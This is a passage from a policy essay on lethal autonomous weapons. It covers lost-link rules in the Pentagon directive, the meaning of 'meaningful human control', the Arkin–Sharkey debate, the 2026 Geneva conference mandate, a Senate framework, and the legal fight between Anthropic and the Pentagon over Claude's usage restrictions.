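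The directive is much less clear about supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels. These need no senior review, and Scharre points out that, unlike weapons on crewed ships, they don't have to be for local defence against sudden or overwhelming attacks to qualify for the exemption. But if the link fails, nobody is supervising them. The directive defines a supervised weapon as one designed so that operators can intervene and stop it, "including in the event of a weapon system failure", and it lists degraded communications and jamming as causes of failure. On a strict reading, a weapon that keeps firing after its operator has lost contact was never a supervised weapon and should have gone through the review. The simplest way to comply would be to make the weapon cease fire when the link fails, but the directive does not explicitly require that.

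An uncrewed vessel that ceases fire when it loses its link would be defenceless, and an enemy could jam it and then sink or capture it. The loss would be expensive, and a captured vessel might reveal secrets, but no sailors would die, whereas a crewed ship that holds fire may lose hundreds of people. The case for automatic self-defence is therefore much weaker for an uncrewed vessel, especially in waters where an approaching boat may belong to fishermen. The exemptions in the 2023 directive do not reflect this difference.

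Decisions like these may soon involve a new headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026, and it would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each armed service will set up its own component. Under an official memo of 30 November, the command is to begin working by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act in time.

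The command's approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, is mainly to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems quickly. It does not mention human judgment or lost links. Under the current directive, combatant commanders must use autonomous weapons in line with the weapons' testing, training and approval, so those limits would also apply to the new commander unless the revision changes them.

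### Should a jammed weapon carry on or abort?

Jamming is so common in modern war that a weapon that always aborts when it loses its link may rarely work. Aborting by default also rewards the enemy for jamming, as any predictable response to a lost link can. When attacks fail, the enemy can still use its guns and launchers to kill soldiers and civilians, and the attacking troops may resort to artillery, which can be less precise than a guided drone. Horowitz adds that American forces may have to fight without reliable communications in the Pacific, where controlling weapons by cable would not help.

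These are strong arguments against aborting in every case, but weaker ones for letting the weapon choose new targets. Letting a drone finish its attack on a selected target already removes much of the reward for jamming, at least near the target. Allowing it to search freely helps mostly when the link fails early or the target has moved, and in those cases the weapon also has the least information.

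An enemy can also exploit autonomy. If jamming makes a drone start to search for targets, an enemy who knows this can jam it near decoys so that it wastes its attack, or near its own side in the hope that it attacks them by mistake. Every drone with the same software would make the same error until someone updated it, and drones without a link could not receive the update. The directive requires testing against adaptive enemies, but testers can include only the tricks they think of.

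The case for aborting is strongest when a mistake would do serious harm and the weapon is cheap. A small drone over a town should generally stop if it cannot find its selected target quickly, because the army loses only a drone and can send another. The case for carrying on is strongest when the target is dangerous, the operator chose it moments ago and little else is nearby, as when a missile is flying towards a warship on the open sea. Letting a weapon choose a new target is hardest to justify, but it could be reasonable for a short time in a small area known to be free of civilians and friendly forces, against targets that are hard to confuse with anything else, such as large warships.

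Commanders can usually check most of these conditions before launch, while they still have communications. The Pentagon could therefore require them to choose the response to a lost link for each mission, with abort as the default. An enemy would find it harder to exploit a response that varied from one mission to the next. The officer who chose the response would also be responsible for the result, which is difficult to arrange when a programmer chose it years earlier.

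## Should human control over lethal force be a binding rule?

Supporters of a strict rule on autonomous weapons want to protect human judgement by forbidding armed forces to leave certain decisions to machines. Their opponents want commanders to be free to judge for themselves, including whether to send out a machine that attacks whatever fits its programmed criteria. Both sides therefore accept fixed rules for some decisions and want human judgement for others. They disagree mainly about whether all states should set the limits together in a treaty or each government should set them for its own forces.

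### What "meaningful human control" would require

The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and many states now want a treaty to require it, though they have not agreed on a definition. Under the definition Horowitz and Scharre proposed in 2015, the people using a weapon make an informed and conscious decision, know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful, and are properly trained to use a weapon that has been properly tested. A commander could meet all these conditions before launch, so a weapon that later lost its communications link could still count as under meaningful human control.

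The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different test in 2018. It requires the weapon to respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it, and at least one person to understand it well enough to answer for what it does. It doesn't require a working communications link either, but it is harder to pass. A drone that kept attacking a vehicle after the crew had surrendered would fail, even if an operator had approved the attack a minute earlier.

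Many campaigners take "meaningful human control" to mean that a person can step in while the weapon is operating. Under that definition, a jammed drone would have to stop, or at least could not look for a new target. Depending on how it is defined, the term could therefore allow or forbid most of what armies want autonomy for, and a treaty that did not define it would leave the main dispute unsettled.

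### The case for binding limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross has made the most detailed of the well-known proposals. Since 2021 it has asked states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot adequately predict, and to ban any use of autonomous weapons against people. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only for a set time, in a set area and where no civilians are present. A person would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off in time.

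The ban on targeting people has a practical basis. Whether someone may lawfully be attacked can depend on a gesture of surrender, a wound or what the person is carrying, and can change in a second. A tank is easier to recognise and usually remains a military object. Campaigners also argue on moral grounds that a machine which selects people by matching them to a profile treats them as data and violates their dignity. Test results can't easily refute this argument because it does not depend on the machine's accuracy. However, the argument is hard to limit to autonomous weapons, since killing people with artillery shows no more respect for their dignity.

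A government that restrains its own forces may fear that its enemies will not do the same. If every government reasons this way, all of them may end up with weapons that most would have preferred nobody to have. A treaty with binding limits gives each government some assurance about the others. It also protects those limits against a commander who is sure that his case is an exception, and against a government that wants to relax them in the middle of a war. Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published four days before the Geneva conference began, that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed" to the technology.

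### The case for a flexible standard

The US government prefers its own standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander can meet before launch. This standard appeals because the right amount of human involvement varies with the situation. A ship's gun that had to wait for approval of each shot would be useless against a salvo of missiles, while a drone over a town may need approval for every attack. No single requirement would protect both the ship and the town. The United States also argued in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks that the aim should be to make machines do what commanders intend. More automation can serve that aim, for example when a guided weapon corrects its course and avoids hitting the house next to its target.

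Treaty supporters can answer much of this by writing exceptions into a binding rule, as the Red Cross does by allowing attacks on purely military objects within limits. Verification is a harder problem. A drone that needs a person's approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and an army could turn one into the other with a software update. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would find it very hard to check what a million cheap drones will do when jammed. A treaty might therefore constrain governments far more if they expect their own courts and press to hold them to it.

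The flexible standard is also hard to verify, because outsiders cannot tell how much judgement a commander used or whether it was enough. The Pentagon wrote the standard for itself and is now revising it on the president's orders. Congress has so far imposed reporting requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that the defence secretary must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, and must report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These requirements let Congress find out if the Pentagon loosens the standard, but do not prevent the Pentagon from doing so.

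### Is existing law enough?

Russia holds that international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, already covers autonomous weapons. Jurist, a legal news site, reports that Russia also referred the Geneva conference to an earlier Russian paper arguing that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

Russia has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the legal premise is sound. A commander who sends out a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians already breaks the law, whatever technology it uses. The law does not need a new clause for each invention, and a treaty that defined autonomy by today's technology could soon be out of date.

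Existing law consists mostly of standards, so someone has to decide after an attack what "feasible" precautions or a "reasonable" belief required. Kaplow's reasoning about rules and standards suggests that standards are poorly suited to automated targeting, because software can make the same choice in thousands of attacks before a court examines one. According to Jurist, most of the governments in Geneva took a similar view, arguing that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting.

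### Could machines obey the law better than soldiers?

A rule that guaranteed human judgement could lead to more civilian deaths if machines broke the laws of war less often than people do. Ronald Arkin has made this argument since the 2000s, most fully in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten said they had mistreated civilians and fewer than half agreed that all non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. Arkin argues that robots would not act out of fear, anger or a desire to avenge dead friends, as soldiers sometimes do, and would not need to protect themselves.

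Arkin also points to the Vincennes, whose crew interpreted what it saw to fit the attack it expected. He thinks a machine could avoid that error. He proposed an "ethical governor", a program that sits between the part of a robot that plans an attack and the weapon. It blocks the attack unless the robot's orders and rules of engagement require it and no law forbids it. Arkin does not claim that such robots are ready. He has supported a moratorium until they can do at least as well as soldiers, but he opposes a permanent ban because it would prevent robots from improving on what soldiers do.

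The roboticist Noel Sharkey has long replied that the governor can only be as good as the information it receives. A rule against shooting civilians does nothing if the robot's sensors cannot identify a person as a civilian. Past incidents partly support both men. The Vincennes's crew misread correct data from the ship's computer, as Arkin would expect. In the Patriot case, the software misclassified the aircraft, and a governor that relied on that classification would have approved the shot.

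Other critics doubt that a lack of emotion is purely an advantage. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that robots would lack compassion as well as anger. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and a dictator who relied on robots would not face that risk. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow raised the problem of who to blame when a robot does something that neither its programmer nor its commander could have foreseen. Punishing either of them may be unfair, and punishing the robot is pointless. Limits on where and how long a weapon can operate reduce this problem, because a commander can better foresee what the weapon will do and so can more fairly be held responsible for it.

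Accuracy per attack is also an incomplete measure. Suppose, with invented figures, that soldiers hit the wrong target in 4% of attacks and machines in 2%. If an army using machines carries out 300 attacks in the time soldiers would carry out 100, it hits six wrong targets instead of four. The machines are better by Arkin's measure, but civilians are worse off unless the extra attacks shorten the war.

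Arkin's claim about what machines could do is plausible for narrow tasks such as recognising a warship at sea. It is a good argument against a treaty that banned every autonomous weapon for ever, but a much weaker one against the Red Cross's limits, which would allow many of the uses where machines are most likely to outperform people. A person and a machine could also work together. A program that could only block a soldier's shot would provide some of the benefit Arkin wants without choosing a target.

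### What states agreed in Geneva

Governments holding these positions met in Geneva in November 2026 at a conference that reviewed the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty has 128 parties and already includes separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

Travers (2026), in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*, describes a possible basis for a future instrument, a text that a group of government experts had worked on for years. Its working drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a compromise between the United States, which prefers "judgement", and campaigners, who prefer "control". "Context-appropriate" allows for the different treatment that a ship's gun and a drone over a town need. The drafts made the phrase somewhat more specific by listing measures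 such as limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation. A weapon could meet those limits without a live communications link if its user had set them carefully enough. But a government could decide that a context called for very little control, so the phrase would restrain armies only to the extent that the listed measures were compulsory.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, recounts how the conference reached its decision. He clearly sympathises with the states that wanted a treaty, but he gives the successive wordings in detail. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday, the first day. Early in the week a clear majority nevertheless backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. By Thursday evening the key words were all in dispute. At about two on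 Saturday morning, the draft text would have had delegates "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was no longer in the text.

The expert group now has a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. States will decide only after the drafting whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Jurist reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms, and that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol.

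Support for binding rules is broad but a little hard to measure, because a state that is open to negotiating them may still reject the result. Stop Killer Robots' headline is *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the same 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". Thöni said the work should establish which weapons the law forbids and which it allows with regulation, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). So he still expects the group to discuss prohibitions, although the word is no longer in the mandate. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

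The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" may matter less than the campaigners fear, because formal negotiations under the stronger wording would also have required consensus. Russia or the United States could have blocked a protocol at the end of those negotiations, just as they can at the end of the drafting. The majority mainly lost a public commitment that would have made blocking more embarrassing.

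Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. After the same convention failed to ban landmines, a group of states agreed their own ban in 1997, and most countries joined it, though the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 five of Russia's neighbours, including Finland and Poland, began to leave that treaty because they feared an invasion. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly create a strong norm, and it would give its members clear limits to write into their own procedures, but it would have the least effect on states under the most pressure to use such weapons.

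### The Senate's framework

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to define human judgement in American law. Its draft of the annual defence bill would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and require that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to the Arms Control Association, an operator would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene in or end an attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe mechanism. The weapon would also have to give the person in charge enough monitoring data and record the data and logic behind each choice of target.

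The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the committee was not trying to slow the department down. The Republican majority accepted most of the draft from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The draft would also write the directive's senior review into law, so a defense secretary could not abolish it alone.

These requirements are more concrete than the directive's general standard, but they are hard to apply when the link is lost. A drone may have a working stop button that its operator cannot use because the signal is jammed. That drone would comply if the law requires only that a weapon have a means of intervention. If the means must work whenever the weapon might attack, many autonomous weapons would fail, including some that could be safe within tight limits of time and area. The summary of the draft does not make clear which reading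 applies. One sentence stating what a weapon must do without its link would settle this.

The records would be useful mainly after a strike. Outsiders still cannot establish how the school at Minab got on the target list, and a log of the data and logic behind that decision would help them find out. However, a drone that explodes on its target would lose its records unless it transmitted them first, and a neural network's "logic" may be a list of numbers that is hard to interpret.

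The committee also wanted a central repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This is perhaps the most useful part of the framework, because it would provide the missing evidence about how often these weapons go wrong. Accidents are too rare for anyone to estimate the rate reliably from a few known cases, but near misses are more common and can reveal the same faults before anyone dies. With such a repository, other crews using the same faulty identification software as the Gettysburg might have been warned. It would work only if units reported honestly, and they are unlikely to do so if a report can end someone's career.

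The Pentagon's independent testing office would be responsible for realistic testing, but the department proposed to cut the office's budget by two-thirds this year. With that cut, the office could struggle to test a growing number of weapons against enemies who adapt, so the legal requirement could have little practical effect.

The framework cannot yet be assumed to be law. The Senate Armed Services Committee did not mention autonomous weapons when it announced the negotiated bill. One section in the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives concerns standards for "networked, autonomous, kinetic capabilities" against small drones. That is a defensive use, and the section's heading does not show whether the bill includes the general requirements for supervision, records and incident reports.

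### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While governments argued about a binding rule, Anthropic tried to keep its own restrictions on how the Pentagon could use Claude. The company had supplied Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked it to replace its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

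According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at a meeting on 24 February 2026 and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a risk to the military supply chain, or possibly use emergency powers to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and the formal supply chain risk designation followed within a week.

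Anthropic's limit was conditional. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but thought that today's most advanced AI systems were too unreliable to power them. His position is similar to Arkin's support for a moratorium. A supplier has some authority on reliability because it knows how its product fails. The company's usage terms also did not obviously interfere with any existing weapon, because the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any comparable model in an autonomous weapon.

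The Pentagon's case was about who should decide, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, argued that a company cannot embed itself in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Officials who answer to voters should set the terms of war, and a contract the public never sees is a poor place for a rule about killing. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work. Emil Michael, the official who ran the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon telephone it in real time to seek an exception. If his account is right, that would have been a bad arrangement, because a force may lose its communications just when it needs the exception.

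But "lawful use" is a much weaker limit than it sounds, because neither American law nor the law of war bans autonomous weapons as such, and the directive that governs them is a policy the Pentagon can change. Accepting the phrase would have left the decision almost entirely to the buyer.

The dispute also resembles the Navy's old argument about locks. The court found that Anthropic's limit was purely contractual. The company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a deployed model. Like the rules for submarine crews before 1997, the contract forbade an action but did not physically prevent it. The Pentagon feared a control closer to a lock, which might block its use of the model during an operation.

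The two courts that have ruled on the case reached opposite results, partly because they applied different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic. She applied a law about the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system. She found no evidence of such a risk and decided that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. She noted that the day after the Pentagon formally found the company to be a danger, it wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She also accepted that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from another supplier.

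On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation of Anthropic by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority read a broader law from 2018 as covering anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work. The risk, it wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It accepted that Anthropic may have no switch to turn Claude off, but pointed out that the company shapes each new version through training and that the military will need new versions. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations.

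Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority's worry is real, and it is the "always" half of the always/never problem. But it applies to any AI model, including one with no contractual limits. At the May hearing, two judges stressed how unpredictable the technology is, and one called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If a model is so unpredictable that the Pentagon can't trust it to keep working, that is also a reason to doubt that it can be trusted to choose targets, as Anthropic argued.

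Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree. Morse's reason was that the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation stands in the meantime.

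Neither court had to decide whether a person should control lethal force. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would protect only a company's right to refuse without being punished. The Pentagon could still buy a model from a supplier that accepts "any lawful use", a term Hegseth has ordered officials to write into every AI contract. Any limits on that model would then have to come from Congress and the revised directive.
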